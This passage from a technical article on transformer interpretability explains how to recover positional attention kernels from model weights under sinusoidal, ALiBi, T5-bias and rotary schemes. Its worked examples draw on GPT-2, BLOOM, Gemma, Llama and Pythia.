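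All of this evidence is behavioural. Voita and colleagues did not examine which frequencies the positional heads used or how symmetric their query-key matrices were. Their results show that positional heads occur with sinusoidal encodings, but cannot confirm that those heads use rotation blocks.

Learned position vectors provide some indirect support. According to Kamoda and colleagues, Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023) found that the position vectors of RoBERTa, an encoder model, become sinusoidal during training, which helps the model give high attention scores to nearby tokens. RoBERTa's vectors don't start from a sinusoidal formula, so sinusoids seem to be a useful solution and not just a convention chosen by the Transformer's designers. The same derivation could then apply to learned vectors, with frequencies estimated from the table of position vectors. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki observed different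 trends in causal models and left those for future work, so their result is weaker evidence about models such as GPT-2.

Hengyu Li's comparison across schemes covers three models with learned absolute embeddings, one with ALiBi and three with rotary embeddings, but none with sinusoidal encodings. XGLM, a family of multilingual decoders from Meta that uses sinusoidal encodings, is an obvious candidate to fill the gap. There appears to be no published analysis of its query-key matrices, though a small or obscure one could exist. The directional fractions above therefore remain predictions.

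### Computing the kernel from the formula

Correcting for position is easier with sinusoidal encodings than with GPT-2's learned ones, because the formula gives every position vector exactly. An analyst doesn't need to extract a table of vectors from the model or work around undertrained positions at the end of the table.

In the 2017 design, Vaswani and colleagues apply LayerNorm after each attention or feed-forward step, so the first attention layer receives the sum of token and position vectors directly. Their query and key projections also have no bias terms. The positional score pᵢᵀ M pⱼ / √d in that layer is therefore exact and does not depend on the tokens. Computing the score for a sinusoidal model that normalises before attention requires the same typical σ as for GPT-2, and the score must include any query bias.

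The score can be written out pair by pair. Let the 2×2 block of M that connects a pair with itself have the rows (m₁₁, m₁₂) and (m₂₁, m₂₂). Expanding the products of sines and cosines, and averaging over many query positions at a fixed distance, gives

K(Δ) = Σ [α cos(Δθ) + β sin(Δθ)] / √d, with α = (m₁₁ + m₂₂)/2 and β = (m₁₂ − m₂₁)/2.

As with GPT-2, the softmax of K estimates the position kernel. The symmetric part of M gives α, and the antisymmetric part gives β. For the previous-token head above, α = cos θ and β = sin θ, which yields cos((Δ − 1)θ). Each pair's preferred distance is the angle of the point (α, β) divided by θ, so an analyst can check whether every pair has a preferred distance of Δ = 1.

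The remaining entries of M connect different frequencies or produce terms that depend on i + j, the sum of the two positions. These terms oscillate as the query moves through the text, and they average out over a long enough range. A pair that takes 60,000 tokens to complete a cycle hardly changes over 500 tokens, so its terms do not average out in a text of that length. Neighbouring frequencies can also stay nearly synchronised for hundreds of tokens. For shorter texts, calculating pᵢᵀ M pⱼ for every pair of positions and averaging along the diagonals, as for GPT-2, is safer and still requires only the weights and the formula. The calculation must also use the model's coordinate order, since some implementations put all the sines before all the cosines.

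The exact result holds only for the first layer because, as in GPT-2, deeper heads receive transformed position vectors. Rotary embeddings use the same kind of frequencies but apply the rotation inside every head, so they need a different correction.

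## BLOOM and ALiBi: a distance penalty outside the weights

BLOOM is a family of multilingual models with up to 176 billion parameters. It adds no position vectors to its input and relies instead on the distance penalty of ALiBi (attention with linear biases). Press, Smith and Lewis designed ALiBi in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) to let models handle texts longer than those they were trained on. According to *BLOOM* (2022), ALiBi also gave smoother training and better results than learned or rotary embeddings at the training length.

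The attention score is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d − mΔ,

where the slope m is a constant for each head. In a model with n heads per layer, head h has the slope 2^(−8h/n), with h running from 1 to n, and every layer uses the same set. Press and colleagues chose these values after trying about ten sets by hand. They also experimented with learning the slopes during training, but those models did not cope well with longer texts, so they fixed the slopes in advance.

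The positional part of the score therefore comes from the model's configuration, not from M. The formula divides only the content score by √d, so an analyst has to divide M's contribution by √d before comparing it with the penalty.

### The kernel with content set to zero

BLOOM-1b1, the ALiBi model in Hengyu Li's comparison, has 24 layers of 16 heads. Its slopes run from 0.707 down to 0.0039. If M is zero, every key scores −mΔ, and in a long text the softmax gives

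weight(Δ) = (1 − e^(−m)) e^(−mΔ).

Each step back multiplies the weight by e^(−m), which is 0.493 for the head with the steepest slope. That head gives 51% of its attention to the current token, 25% to the previous one and 12% to the one before that. The table shows the same calculation for other heads, numbered from 1 to match the slope formula. All of these figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in the trained model.

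| Head | Slope | Current token | Previous token | Nearest tokens needed for 90% of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 51% | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 39% | 24% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 22% | 17% | 10 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 37 |
| 12 | 0.0156 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 148 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 590 |

The penalty alone produces local heads, with windows from a few tokens to several hundred, but never a previous-token head, because the current token always has the smallest penalty. A steeper slope would not change this. In a long text, the previous token receives a share e^(−m)(1 − e^(−m)) of the attention, where m is the slope. This share cannot exceed 25%, and BLOOM-1b1's steepest head is already almost at that limit. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM has 112 heads per layer, and its steepest slope, 0.95, puts 61% of the attention on the current token and 24% on the previous one.

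In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) used such content-free kernels to predict how strongly each position in a 256-token text influences next-token prediction in BLOOM, MPT and Falcon. They averaged the kernels over heads and combined them across layers, using a measured estimate of how much attention changes the token vectors in each layer. On web texts, the predicted and measured influence profiles differed by 0.02 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. The mask and the fixed slopes thus seem to explain much of these models' average preference for some positions over others. But averaging over heads can hide large differences between them, so the result doesn't show that any particular head follows its own fixed kernel.

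### What M must add to make a previous-token head

A head with a steep slope acts more like a previous-token head if its content scores suppress the current token. Removing the current token leaves the ratios among the other weights unchanged, so the previous token gets 51% of the attention in BLOOM-1b1's steepest head. If the current token's content score is only 2 lower than the other tokens' scores, the previous token still gets 45% and the current token gets 12%.

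One way to do this is for M to give low scores to matching vectors, as head 2 of layer 2 does in GPT-2 small. A matrix that does only this can be a negative multiple of the identity on some subspace. It is then symmetric and has a directional fraction of zero, even though the head attends mostly backwards. This would fit Hengyu Li's finding that BLOOM-1b1's strongest previous-token heads are not rotational, but the finding does not show that those heads work this way.

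Attention to the previous token can exceed 51% only if M raises that token's score above those of earlier tokens. With the current token already removed, the steepest head needs an advantage of about 2.2 to reach 90%, while the flattest needs about 7.7. Two heads with the same previous-token score can therefore require quite different contributions from M.

In the first layer, a token's vector is the same wherever it appears in the text, so M can respond to word pairs that often occur together but cannot distinguish a token one position back from the same token five positions back. In later layers, M could produce positional behaviour by matching content. For example, an earlier local head could copy part of the previous token's identity into the current vector, and a later head could then attend to the token that matches it. This could fail when the same token also appears elsewhere nearby.

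### Two errors in an unadjusted analysis

An analyst who looks only at M will miss many local heads, like the hypothetical ALiBi head whose M was zero. Heads 1 and 16 of BLOOM-1b1 could have the same M and still attend over windows of 4 and 590 tokens, respectively.

The opposite error is to attribute locality to training when the slopes fixed it beforehand. Suppose an analyst counts every head with a previous-token score above 0.2, one of the cut-offs in Hengyu Li's analysis. With content set to zero, heads 1, 2 and 3 in each layer score about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.21. BLOOM-1b1 has 24 layers, so 72 of its 384 heads would pass the cut-off before any training. If the analyst then looked in M for the source of this behaviour, any pattern they found could be unrelated to it.

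An analyst also cannot assume that steep heads are local. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) reports that in four sizes of BLOOM, the heads that collapse onto the first token of the text are concentrated among those with the steepest slopes. This is surprising because the first token has the largest penalty, so a collapsed steep head must have learned content scores large enough to outweigh it. For BLOOM-1b1's steepest head to give half its attention to a token 100 positions back, that token's content score would have to exceed those of nearby tokens by about 71. The required advantage grows with distance, so the collapse may look different in short and long texts.

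### Adding the penalty back

The adjustment for ALiBi is simple because the penalty is known exactly. Let C(Δ) be the average content score at distance Δ, after division by √d. The head's full preference for each distance is

K(Δ) = C(Δ) − mΔ,

and the softmax of K estimates the position kernel, as it does for GPT-2. C is the learned part and −mΔ is the fixed part.

For a first-layer head, C can be computed from the weights. BLOOM normalises each token's vector separately and adds no position vector, so it avoids the complication that LayerNorm causes in GPT-2. On random tokens, C has one value at Δ = 0, where each token attends to itself, and another at all greater distances. The slope and the difference between these two values determine the estimated kernel. The earlier example with 12% and 45% corresponds to a difference of −2. For deeper heads, as in GPT-2, finding C generally requires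 running the model.

An analysis should report both parts as well as their sum. The sum is the right quantity for comparing how BLOOM and GPT-2 heads attend, while C is the right one for measuring what training contributed. GPT-2's position bias belongs to the learned part. BLOOM learned M with the penalty in place, so M may partly compensate for it. C therefore doesn't show how the head would have behaved if the model had trained without a penalty.

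Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that rotary embeddings do not allow this separation. The rotation acts on the content-dependent queries and keys, so setting the content scores to zero also removes the positional signal.

### T5: biases that the model learns

A positional term outside M can also be learned. T5, an encoder-decoder model described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), adds a number to each attention score, as ALiBi does, but takes the number from a trained table. Each head has 32 entries, and each entry covers a range of distances (a bucket). All layers share the table, so head 5 has the same biases in every layer.

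Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023), in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, give the rule for the encoder. Half of the entries are for the current token and those before it, and half are for later tokens. Distances 0 to 7 each have their own entry. After that, entries cover wider ranges, such as 8 to 11, 12 to 15 and 16 to 22, until a single entry covers every distance from 91 upwards.

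With content set to zero, an analyst can read a head's preferences from this table and apply the softmax to get its kernel. Unlike a slope, the table can favour any distance that has its own entry. If the entry for Δ = 1 exceeds all others by 8.4, the head gives 90% of its attention to the previous token in a 512-token text, even if M is zero. In Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned version of T5, Chi and colleagues found one encoder head whose biases favour nearby tokens and another whose biases suppress them, leaving distant tokens accessible.

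Kazemnejad and colleagues saw a similar contrast in small models they trained the same way with different positional schemes. ALiBi heads attended mainly to recent positions, while heads with T5's biases attended to both near and distant ones. T5's positional term is therefore part of the learned kernel, even though it lies outside M. But T5's layers share this term, and only M can explain why two heads with the same biases behave differently.

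### When low precision changes the kernel

The kernel a model uses can differ from the formula because computers store numbers with limited precision. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, show that ALiBi's penalty eventually becomes so large that the softmax returns exactly zero. This happens when a key scores about 92 below the highest-scoring key in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, or about 103 below it in 32-bit arithmetic. They call a head blind to tokens beyond that point.

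For a model with 16 heads and zero content scores, they calculate that attention weights reach zero at a distance of 124 tokens in the steepest head and 22,358 in the flattest. These limits assume a cutoff at a penalty of 87.3, where numbers start to lose precision. A cutoff of 92.2 would give 131 and 23,601. For a token about 2,048 positions into a text, 36.6% of the weights across the 16 heads are zero. A content-score advantage of 10 moves the limit by 14 tokens in the steepest head and by 2,560 in the flattest.

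Schröder and colleagues measured the zeroed weights in BLOOM-560M, Falcon-RW and MPT, and the results closely followed the calculated curve. They conclude that the problem affects all earlier models trained with ALiBi, including every size of BLOOM as well as Baichuan-13B and Jais. BLOOM-1b1 has the same slopes as BLOOM-560M, so the same limits apply to it.

This hardly matters for identifying previous-token and local heads. The formula gives the steepest head a weight of about 10⁻³⁸ at 124 tokens, so replacing that with zero has no visible effect on the kernel. The effect on training could be larger, because a weight of exactly zero passes no learning signal back, so a steep head might never learn to use distant tokens. Schröder and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. When they trained small models with slopes chosen to avoid blindness, one retrieval score rose from 0.93 to 0.98 and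 another fell from 0.68 to 0.48, but those slopes also removed the heads with the most local attention.

Schröder and colleagues state that MPT's code clips the bias, and they list limits of 10 and 2,000 tokens, both of which correspond to a penalty of about 8. A penalty capped at 8 could not produce zeros on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the underflow they measured in MPT. If the cap exists, the steepest head in a 2,048-token text would give 28% of its attention to tokens at least ten positions back, compared with practically none under the uncapped formula. An analyst should therefore take the bias from the code that runs the model.

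BLOOM's code adds mj, where j is the key's position, instead of subtracting mΔ. The two forms give the same softmax output in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ. Near position 2,000, the steepest head's bias is about 1,414, and bfloat16 can represent only every eighth whole number in that range. If an implementation stores the bias in this format, about eleven neighbouring keys get the same value, and the penalty no longer distinguishes the current token from the previous one. Computing the bias in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this, but the resulting kernel describes the model only if the model's own code also uses 32-bit arithmetic for the bias.

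## Gemma, Llama and Pythia: rotary embeddings

Gemma, Llama and Pythia use rotary position embedding (RoPE). Each head rotates its queries and keys by angles that grow with position, and the score depends on the difference between the angles. The models add no position vectors to their input and no distance penalty to their scores. RoPE uses the same kind of frequencies as the sinusoidal encodings of 2017, but the rotation happens after W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys, so M does not include it.

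### How the rotation works

A head cuts its query and key, each with d entries, into d/2 pairs of coordinates. Pair t has the frequency

θ_t = base^(−2t/d), with t running from 0 to d/2 − 1.

The head turns pair t of the query at position i by the angle iθ_t, and pair t of the key at position j by jθ_t, so θ_t is the angle that pair t turns per token. With the usual base of 10,000, this angle is one radian for the fastest pair and about 1/10,000 of a radian for the slowest.

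Each pair is an arrow in a plane, and the dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Let φ_t be the angle from the key's arrow to the query's arrow before the rotation. Afterwards the angle is φ_t + iθ_t − jθ_t, or φ_t + Δθ_t. The two positions now matter only through their distance, and the score is

score(i, j) = Σ |q_t| |k_t| cos(Δθ_t + φ_t) / √d,

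where |q_t| and |k_t| are the lengths of the arrows. This is the earlier expression (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ R_Δ (W_K xⱼ) / √d written out, with R_Δ turning pair t of the key by −Δθ_t.

To build a previous-token head from a single pair with θ = 1, let both arrows have length 1 and turn the query back by one step, so that φ = −1. If we leave out √d, the score is cos(Δ − 1).

| Δ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
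| Score | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.96 | 0.9998 |

The score peaks in the right place, but as with a single sinusoidal pair, it nearly reaches that peak again at Δ = 7. At Δ = 45, after almost exactly seven turns, the score is practically the same as at Δ = 1.

Using several frequencies removes these false peaks. If a 64-dimensional head turns the query back by one step in all 32 pairs, the score is 32 at Δ = 1, 30.9 at Δ = 0 and Δ = 2, and 23.6 at Δ = 7. The previous token scores 1.08 higher than its neighbours, and the eight fastest pairs account for 1.07 of that difference because the slow pairs contribute almost the same amount at all short distances.

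Rotary embeddings do not in general make nearby tokens score higher, despite the common belief that they weaken attention with distance. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that for any nonzero query and any chosen distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. Scores do decay with distance when every query and key is a vector of ones, the case the scheme's inventors considered. Analysts therefore cannot assume that rotary embeddings have a built-in preference for recent tokens, as ALiBi does.

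### M gives the score at distance zero

At Δ = 0 there is no rotation, and the score is xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d. M alone therefore gives the score two tokens would have if they were at the same position. In a real text this happens only when a token attends to itself, so the model never computes this score for any other pair.

In the example with one pair, M gives 0.54, which is the score for the current token and doesn't show the peak at Δ = 1. A second head that turns the query forward by one step instead of back also gives 0.54, but it scores cos(Δ + 1), which is −0.42 at the previous token. Two heads with identical M can therefore have opposite preferences.

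A rotary head and a sinusoidal head can also have the same positional score but different directional fractions. Suppose every token vector contains a coordinate equal to 1, and the rotary head computes its query and key from this coordinate alone. Its M then has a single nonzero entry, 0.54, on the diagonal. This matrix is symmetric and has real eigenvalues, so its directional and rotational fractions are both zero. A sinusoidal head with one rotation block at θ = 1 has the same positional score, cos(Δ − 1), but a directional fraction of 0.84. Trained rotary heads have other components in M, so their fractions may be well above zero, but the example shows that previous-token behaviour does not require a directional M.

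The error from ignoring the rotation depends on both frequency and distance. A pair that turns 0.0001 radian per token turns only 0.1 radian over 1,000 tokens, which changes a cosine near its peak by half a percent. M is therefore a reasonable guide to a head that compares content through slow pairs, but it is least reliable for previous-token heads, which depend on fast pairs.

### Real part and rotary phase

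The missing part of the score is also in the weights, and one can extract it by treating each pair separately. Let u_t and v_t be the two rows of W_Q that produce pair t of the query, and let r_t and s_t be the corresponding rows of W_K, all written as columns. Define a complex matrix M_t with

Re(M_t) = u_t r_tᵀ + v_t s_tᵀ and Im(M_t) = u_t s_tᵀ − v_t r_tᵀ.

Write M₀ for the contribution of any coordinates that the model does not rotate. Expanding the cosine in the score formula gives

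score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ [M₀ + Σ cos(Δθ_t) Re(M_t) + Σ sin(Δθ_t) Im(M_t)] xⱼ / √d.

Setting Δ to zero removes every sine and turns every cosine into 1, so M = M₀ + Σ Re(M_t). The matrices Im(M_t), the rotary phase, do not appear in M at all. They determine how the score changes when the distance is reversed while the two token vectors keep their roles:

score(Δ) − score(−Δ) = 2 Σ sin(Δθ_t) xᵢᵀ Im(M_t) xⱼ / √d.

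A causal model never uses negative distances, but the difference still shows whether the head can tell one direction from the other. In the one-pair example, the real part contributes 0.54 cos Δ and the imaginary part contributes 0.84 sin Δ. Their sum is cos(Δ − 1), which peaks at Δ = 1, whereas the real part alone would peak at the current token.

This decomposition comes from Hengyu Li's preprint, which writes the previous token as Δ = −1 and so reverses the sign of Im(M_t). Full attention scores computed from these matrices and the frequencies matched the models' own scores to about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) splits the score into the same cosine and sine parts, but starts from queries and keys instead of weights.

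The rotary phase is easy to confuse with the antisymmetric part of M. The antisymmetric part describes how the attention score, before rotation, changes when two tokens swap query and key roles, while the phase describes how the score changes when they keep their roles but swap positions in the text. Under sinusoidal encodings, position is part of the token's vector, so the antisymmetric part of M can produce a preference for the previous token. A rotary head can produce the same preference through the phase, whatever the antisymmetric part is.

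### Why the head needs something that all tokens share

The one-pair example assumed that every query points in one direction and every key in another. But token vectors differ, and a rotary head has no position vector to use instead. If the keys of different tokens averaged to zero, the scores at Δ = 1 would also average to zero for any query, because the score is linear in the key. The head could then give some previous tokens positive scores only by giving others negative scores. To attend to the previous token whatever it is, the head needs a component that all queries share and another that all keys share.

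Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, reached this conclusion when trying to build a previous-token head by hand. Wendler's solution assumes that one coordinate of every token vector is 1, set by either the architecture or an earlier layer. The key weights copy this constant into each pair of coordinates, and the query weights do the same but rotate the result back by one position. Wendler tested the construction on sequences of 20 tokens with 64-dimensional heads, multiplying the query by 1, 10 and 100. By the calculation above, a factor of 100 makes the previous token's score 108 higher than its neighbours' scores, or 13.5 higher after division by √64, so the previous token gets almost all the attention.

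The same reasoning gives the average score at each distance Δ. If the tokens at the two positions are unrelated, the variable parts average out, leaving m_Qᵀ R_Δ m_K / √d, where m_Q is the average query and m_K is the average key. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that if m_Q is m_K rotated back by the target distance, this average is a weighted sum of cosines that peaks at the target. The result excludes Δ = 0, where the query and key are related because they come from the same token.

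Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for such shared components in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, they selected heads that gave an average of at least 10% of their attention to one fixed distance between 0 and 4 tokens. When they replaced the prompts with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of that attention, and many gave the distance more than before, so the pattern depends little on meaning.

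Cheng and colleagues then collected each head's queries before rotation and measured how much of their total squared size lay along a single direction, and did the same for the keys. In each model, the average share for the selected heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. But the weight matrices were not close to rank one. Wendler had suggested finding purely positional heads from the weights alone, by looking for query and key matrices of rank one, and that search would miss these heads. The heads' queries look alike because of how the weights and the token vectors combine, so an analyst needs both to detect the similarity.

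Cheng and colleagues traced the shared component to its source only in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, all token vectors share a component in a common direction, which the selected heads' weights pick out. The alignment is strong in Gemma and moderate in Llama. In Qwen, they attribute the shared component to large bias vectors in the queries and keys. This explanation is uncertain because the sentence reporting the measurement describes the contribution from the tokens as much larger than the biases, which would suggest the opposite.

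In GPT-2, the key bias shifts all of a query's scores equally, so the softmax cancels it. With rotary embeddings, the key bias contributes the term qᵢᵀ R_Δ b_K, which changes with distance and does not cancel. If a model has both query and key biases, b_Qᵀ R_Δ b_K adds a purely positional score that lies entirely outside M. Appending a constant 1 to every normalised token vector, and the biases to W_Q and W_K as an extra column, includes all these terms in the per-frequency matrices.

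### Zero content and constant content

For BLOOM, setting the content scores to zero isolated the positional part. In a rotary model without biases, the same step leaves nothing to rotate, so every allowed token gets the same attention and the resulting flat kernel provides no information about the head.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that when every position has the same nonzero vector, any non-degenerate rotary head attends unevenly to at least some positions. The resulting kernel depends on the vector chosen, because the two-dimensional query and key components that RoPE rotates can differ in length and angle from token to token. Averaging over many tokens is therefore safer than relying on one repeated token.

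Even an average kernel may hide interactions between content and position. We can split each query into the shared part m_Q and a remainder that varies with the token, and split each key the same way. Multiplying these out gives four terms, each with R_Δ in the middle, so all four can depend on relative position. In GPT-2's first layer, one of the terms depended on content alone, and the terms that mixed content with position had relatively small effects. The rotary formula doesn't guarantee a similar separation. Gibson gives the example of a head that prefers one token to another at even positions and reverses the preference at odd ones. No single kernel would describe such a head, and a preliminary look at Pythia could not rule out this kind of behaviour.

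Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that clearly mixes position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that opens the text. The fast-rotating pairs of dimensions detect the apostrophe one step back. One slow pair, which turns by only about a quarter of a circle over the model's full context of 8,000 tokens, produces the default attention to the opening token. It contributes about −85 to the attention score of an ordinary token and +25 to that of the opening token, or −5.3 and +1.6 after division by √256. The head's previous-token score would depend on how many apostrophes the test texts contained.

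### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Gemma 7B has 128 pairs in each head. Barbero and colleagues estimated how much each pair could matter from the lengths of its query and key arrows, because the product of those lengths limits what the pair can add to the score. In every layer, the slowest pairs had the longest arrows when averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations and all 16 heads. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for their use of the fastest pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token, which they call a diagonal pattern, and head 8 attends to the previous one. They report that strong use of the highest frequencies identified positional heads with remarkable consistency. They computed the queries and keys on text, so this was not yet a weight-only probe.

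To find out how the heads work, they compared the actual scores with the largest possible scores for queries and keys of the same lengths. The table covers the tokens in one short text for which they report both scores.

| Head | Score at Δ = 0 | Score at Δ = 1 | Favoured score as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, head 8 (previous token) | −1.6 to 5.2 | 13.7 to 35.3 | 18% to 45% |
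| First layer, head 5 (current token) | 91 to 383 | 29 to 82 | 70% to 81% |
| Last layer, head 8 (current token) | 46 to 105 | −10 to 33 | 80% to 91% |

The first row shows the misreading of M in a real model. The previous-token head's scores are near zero at Δ = 0, where M gives the exact score, but exceed 13 one step back. An analyst who looked only at Δ = 0 could mistake it for a weak head with no particular preference.

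Barbero and colleagues also prove that a rotary head can put as much of its attention as desired on the current or previous token, for any fixed text length. The proof uses the construction from the one-pair example, in which all queries are equal, all keys are equal, and one of the two is turned by a step. Lengthening the arrows then sharpens the peak without limit. With one pair at θ = 1, longer texts require very long arrows. To give the previous token nine times as much attention as the token at Δ = 45, the product of the query and key lengths, divided by √d, would have to be about 14,000. Trained heads can avoid this by using several frequencies.

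Barbero and colleagues describe Gemma's heads as strikingly similar to this construction. The table supports that for the current-token heads, but the previous-token head reaches less than half of its maximum. They expected this because the head has to learn a different rotation for every pair. Its queries and keys are still much better aligned than random 256-dimensional vectors, which would be nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 8B, they confirmed that one current-token head in the last layer uses fast pairs heavily, but they did not report a previous-token head.

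A second proof concerns heads with no positional encoding. In a text made of an opening token followed by the same word twice, the two copies have the same vector, and therefore the same key and score, so neither can get more than half of the attention. Such a head therefore cannot reliably attend to the current or previous token. The argument applies to a single head whose inputs contain no positional information. In later layers, the two copies may already differ because of earlier heads, which Kazemnejad and colleagues showed is possible in principle.

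Without the rotation, M describes exactly this kind of head. Gemma's previous-token head is in the first layer, where repeated words have identical vectors. Whatever statistic is computed from it, M alone is therefore the query-key matrix of a head that provably could not attend to the previous token.

### What differs between rotary families

Restoring the rotation makes a rotary head comparable with heads in other schemes, but only if it is the rotation that the model uses. The families differ in at least six ways.

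| What differs | Examples | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10,000 in Gemma 7B, 500,000 in Llama 3 | Compare pairs by frequency in radians per token, not by index |
| Pairing | Neighbouring coordinates, or coordinate t with t + d/2 | Follow the model's code and check by reconstructing scores |
| Share of coordinates rotated | 25% in Pythia, 100% in Llama 3 | Keep M₀ as a separate term that does not change with distance |
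| Layers without rotation | Some layers of Llama 4 | Set all angles to zero in those layers |
| Normalised queries and keys | Qwen3 | Include the learned gains and divide by typical lengths |
| Frequencies changed after training | Models extended to longer texts | Use the frequencies in force when the model runs |

In a 128-dimensional head, pair 17 of 64 completes a turn in 63 tokens with a rotary base of 10,000 and in 167 tokens with a base of 500,000. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token at both bases, but every later pair turns more slowly with the larger base. Sixteen pairs turn faster than 0.1 radian per token at 10,000, compared with 12 at 500,000. The total weight a head puts on its first 16 pairs would therefore measure different things in models with different bases.

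How coordinates are paired is a likely source of silent errors. The formulas in Barbero and colleagues' paper pair neighbouring coordinates, while its code pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with one in the second half. Using the wrong pairing assigns the weights to the wrong frequencies and makes every M_t wrong. M stays the same, so checking M won't reveal the mistake, but reconstructing a few of the model's actual scores at nonzero distances will.

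Models differ in the share of each head's coordinates they rotate. According to *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia rotate 25%, Phi-2 rotates 40%, and Nemotron-4-340B rotates 50%. The Llama series and most Qwen models rotate all coordinates, but Qwen3-Next went back to 25%. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the score of a partly rotated head as one sum over the rotated pairs plus another over the remaining coordinates. The second sum is M₀, for which M is correct at every distance.

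Partial rotation also changes which frequencies are available. Pythia-410M rotates 16 of the 64 coordinates in a head and spreads the full range of frequencies over eight pairs. Only two of these pairs turn faster than 0.1 radian per token, compared with eight in a fully rotated head of the same size and base. Barbero and colleagues instead kept the usual frequencies and stopped rotating only the slowest pairs. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, leaving the slowest quarter unrotated lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text. Two models that rotate the same share of coordinates can therefore have different sets of frequencies.

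Developers seem to have little performance reason to settle on one share of coordinates to rotate. Khan and colleagues trained models with about one billion and eight billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. All versions that rotated at least 10% of the coordinates ended with similar losses, while versions with no rotation or only one rotated pair per head did worse. Heads in different families could therefore rely on M₀ and the rotated pairs to quite different degrees, even if the models predict text about equally well.

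**Layers without rotation.** Khan and colleagues mention that some large models skip the rotation in certain layers. In those layers, M gives the complete score apart from biases. But any positional preference has to come from information that other layers put into the token vectors, as in the deeper layers of GPT-2. The analyst has to run the model to estimate those vectors.

**Normalised queries and keys.** Some models divide each query and key by its own root-mean-square size and multiply the entries by learned gains before rotating them. The gains belong in W_Q and W_K when computing M_t. The division cannot be folded into a fixed matrix, because the sizes vary from token to token. Dividing by a query's size scales all of that query's scores by the same factor, while dividing by a key's size affects how that key ranks against others. Doubling W_Q has no effect in such a model, so the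 size of M is not meaningful there and cannot be usefully compared with the size of M in Llama 3.

**Changed frequencies.** Developers often slow the rotation after training so that a model can handle longer texts. If they divide all frequencies by four and leave the weights unchanged, a head that used to peak at Δ = 1 will peak at Δ = 4. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that previous-token heads can drift in this way towards tokens further back. The widely used YaRN method treats all heads alike, but *AdaRoPE* argues that each head should learn its own frequencies. In a model trained that way, the frequencies are weights that differ between heads, so even two heads in one layer may need different rotations.

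Several of these adjustments apply to the 2026 models in Jiguo Li's survey. In GLM-5, M₀ covers three quarters of each head. In Qwen3.6, the softmax formulas here hold only for the full-attention layers. An analyst should treat the full-attention layers of Kimi K3 like the unrotated layers above. The survey is a secondary source, so exact values should come from the models' configuration files.

### Estimating the kernel from weights

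The average score derived above supplies the rotary counterpart to the kernels for GPT-2 and BLOOM. For Δ ≥ 1, it is

K(Δ) = m_Qᵀ R_Δ m_K / √d.

In the first layer, m_Q is W_Q times the average normalised token vector, plus any query bias, and m_K is computed the same way from W_K and any key bias. The embedding table contains the token vectors, so this step needs no forward pass. Rare tokens count as much as common ones unless the analyst weights them by frequency. At Δ = 0, the query and key come from the same token, so the average of xᵀ M x / √d over tokens, plus any bias terms, replaces the formula. As with the other schemes, the softmax of K estimates the position kernel.

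Writing K as a sum of cosines, one per pair, each with its own length and angle, provides a further check. In a previous-token head, each pair that contributes strongly should have φ_t close to −θ_t, up to multiples of 2π. If the strong pairs peak at different distances, a peak in K at Δ = 1 may be an artifact of averaging. Hengyu Li's kernels for the top previous-token heads of Pythia-410M, averaged over real text, peak at the previous token and then oscillate, as expected of a sum of a few cosines.

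For deeper layers, the averages have to come from running the model. It also makes sense to compute them separately for early and late positions, because the formula assumes that the average query is the same throughout the text, but the causal mask and earlier heads can make it change.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026), a workshop abstract, describes a probe that uses only the weights and the rotation. It compares the query-key matrix at distance Δ, W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K, with M. The measure, ρ, is the squared size of their difference divided by the squared size of M, averaged over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If ρ is zero, the head gives any pair of tokens the same score at all of these distances.

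Bento tested ρ on induction heads, which match content and should need little rotation. In four models without biases, from SmolLM2-135M to Mistral-7B, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, and in TinyLlama they were among the lowest 7%. This is good evidence that a rotary model's weights contain usable information about position once the rotation is included.

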